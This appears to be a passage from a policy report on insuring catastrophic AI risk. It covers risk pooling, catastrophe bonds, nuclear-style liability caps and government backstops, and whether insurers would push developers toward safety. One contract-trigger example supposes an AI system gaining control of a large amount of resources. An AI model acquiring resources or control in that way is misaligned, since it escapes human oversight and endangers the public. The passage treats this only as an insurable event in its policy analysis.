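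A mutual for frontier developers would have very few members. Pooling five independent risks reduces the spread per risk to 45% of a single risk's spread if the variance is finite, 58% at α = 1.5 and 86% at α = 1.1. At α = 0.8, pooling raises it to about 150%. A better argument for a mutual is that members would have a reason to inspect one another. Nuclear operators founded an inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident, and Trout and colleagues say serious incidents have fallen sharply since.

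Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up cash, receive a yearly payment, and lose some or all of the cash if a defined catastrophe happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose such bonds for AI developers. They guess that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average and demand a yearly payment of 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

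Investors in a catastrophe bond can't lose more than they put in, so the developer bears any loss above that amount. Even a $5 billion bond would cover only half the cost of the smallest catastrophe in the running example. Because the investors' loss is capped, the bond's price would also provide little information about α for losses above the cap.

Defining the catastrophe in the contract is difficult. If payment depended on a court awarding damages, it could take years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not cover the disaster that actually happens. Reti and Weil also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose money on the bonds while their other investments were losing value. They argue that a lack of buyers at plausible prices might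 mean the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors didn't trust the trigger.

### Liability and backstops on the nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special liability rule for AI catastrophes, based on the one for nuclear power. Liability would be strict, so developers would have to pay even if they had been careful. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, and it would be capped. Developers would have to carry insurance.

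Trout defends the limit by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway and that unlimited cover would be too expensive to buy. He also argues that a limit far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But doing less may be the right response to a large expected cost. If the limit spares developers much of that cost, they may build systems whose risks outweigh their benefits.

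Somebody else has to bear the losses above any such limit. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that in the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. The Paris Convention, which covers nuclear accidents in much of Europe, also has three layers, but their minimums total only €1.5 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists these minimums as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million from a fund backed by several states.

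The next table shows how much of the expected cost of a catastrophe in the running example lies above various limits, assuming losses cannot exceed $100 trillion.

| Limit | Share above it, α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.5 billion (the two private nuclear layers) | 57% | 82% | 95% |
| $20 billion (the most one company can insure) | 47% | 76% | 94% |
| $200 billion (Trout's suggested order of magnitude) | 14% | 49% | 81% |
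| $1.1 trillion (all American property and casualty surplus) | 6% | 32% | 68% |

If a government covered all losses above $13.5 billion, its expected cost would be about $170 million a year at α = 1.5, $570 million at α = 1.1 and $2.6 billion at α = 0.8. With the $80 quadrillion ceiling instead, the cost at α = 0.8 would be about $11.5 billion a year. Including a separate chance of human extinction would add far more to the total, but a government could not cover that loss because it would no longer exist.

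CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop with layers like these, but wait for better data on losses before setting the amounts. It prefers this to the American terrorism insurance programme, which works more like a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness. It also warns that the nuclear precedent fits AI poorly. The country's hundred or so commercial reactors are all at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could harm thousands of companies in unrelated industries. The law would have to specify which failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Otherwise, the courts could spend years deciding whether the government owed anything. After the NotPetya cyber attack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over $1.4 billion until 2024 because the policies excluded acts of war.

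The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated, and expect a market for AI cover to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. That argument leaves out the backstop's effect on behaviour, since developers who expect the government to pay for the worst losses have less reason to prevent them.

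*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers for its protection according to their risk and spend the money on research to reduce that risk. Trout describes the fee for extinction risk as in effect a tax on the danger, since nobody could collect a payout. At the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction assumed earlier, a fee equal to the full expected cost would be $8 trillion a year, which developers could not pay. If the chance were a hundred times lower, the fee would be too, so the government would need to know the probability to set a sensible fee.

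### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Insurance might be worth requiring even if it paid for little of the tail, provided that it made catastrophes less likely. Insurance weakens a company's incentive to be careful (moral hazard), but insurers can also inspect the company, charge it more for taking risks, or refuse to cover it. Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and that this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Before such an accident happens, the company doesn't face the kind of pressure that customers can put on it over a bad product.

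Trout finds several reasons to expect developers to take too little care. They are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits competitors, an accident at one company would hurt the reputation of all of them, and founders tend to be overconfident. He concludes that a $20 billion claim would threaten mainly smaller companies, because the largest technology companies have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers' inability to pay for the damage they cause is therefore a smaller part of the problem than he had expected.

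He doesn't think ordinary insurance would correct these problems. A broad requirement would let developers buy cheap, shallow cover from competing insurers. He favours a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes, encourages a single specialist insurer or mutual, and prevents developers from meeting it with a captive insurer alone.

Cyber insurance gives reason for doubt. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, checked their customers' security only superficially, and paid ransoms that may have financed further attacks. Trout's proposal for a single insurer addresses the problem of competition. Nuclear insurance is a more encouraging example, but nuclear insurers could inspect a small number of reactors that changed slowly, whereas AI models change every few months. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although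 it did not fund the research.

An insurer's incentive to prevent losses also stops at the policy limit. With a limit of $20 billion, it would lose no more from a $20 trillion catastrophe than from a $20 billion one. It would have good reason to make both less likely, but no financial reason to pay for precautions that only keep a $20 billion accident from getting worse. Trout expects measures against insurable catastrophes to also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two are correlated. That seems plausible if both could result from the same weakness, such as poor control over what a model can access, but less so if the worst outcomes need separate precautions.
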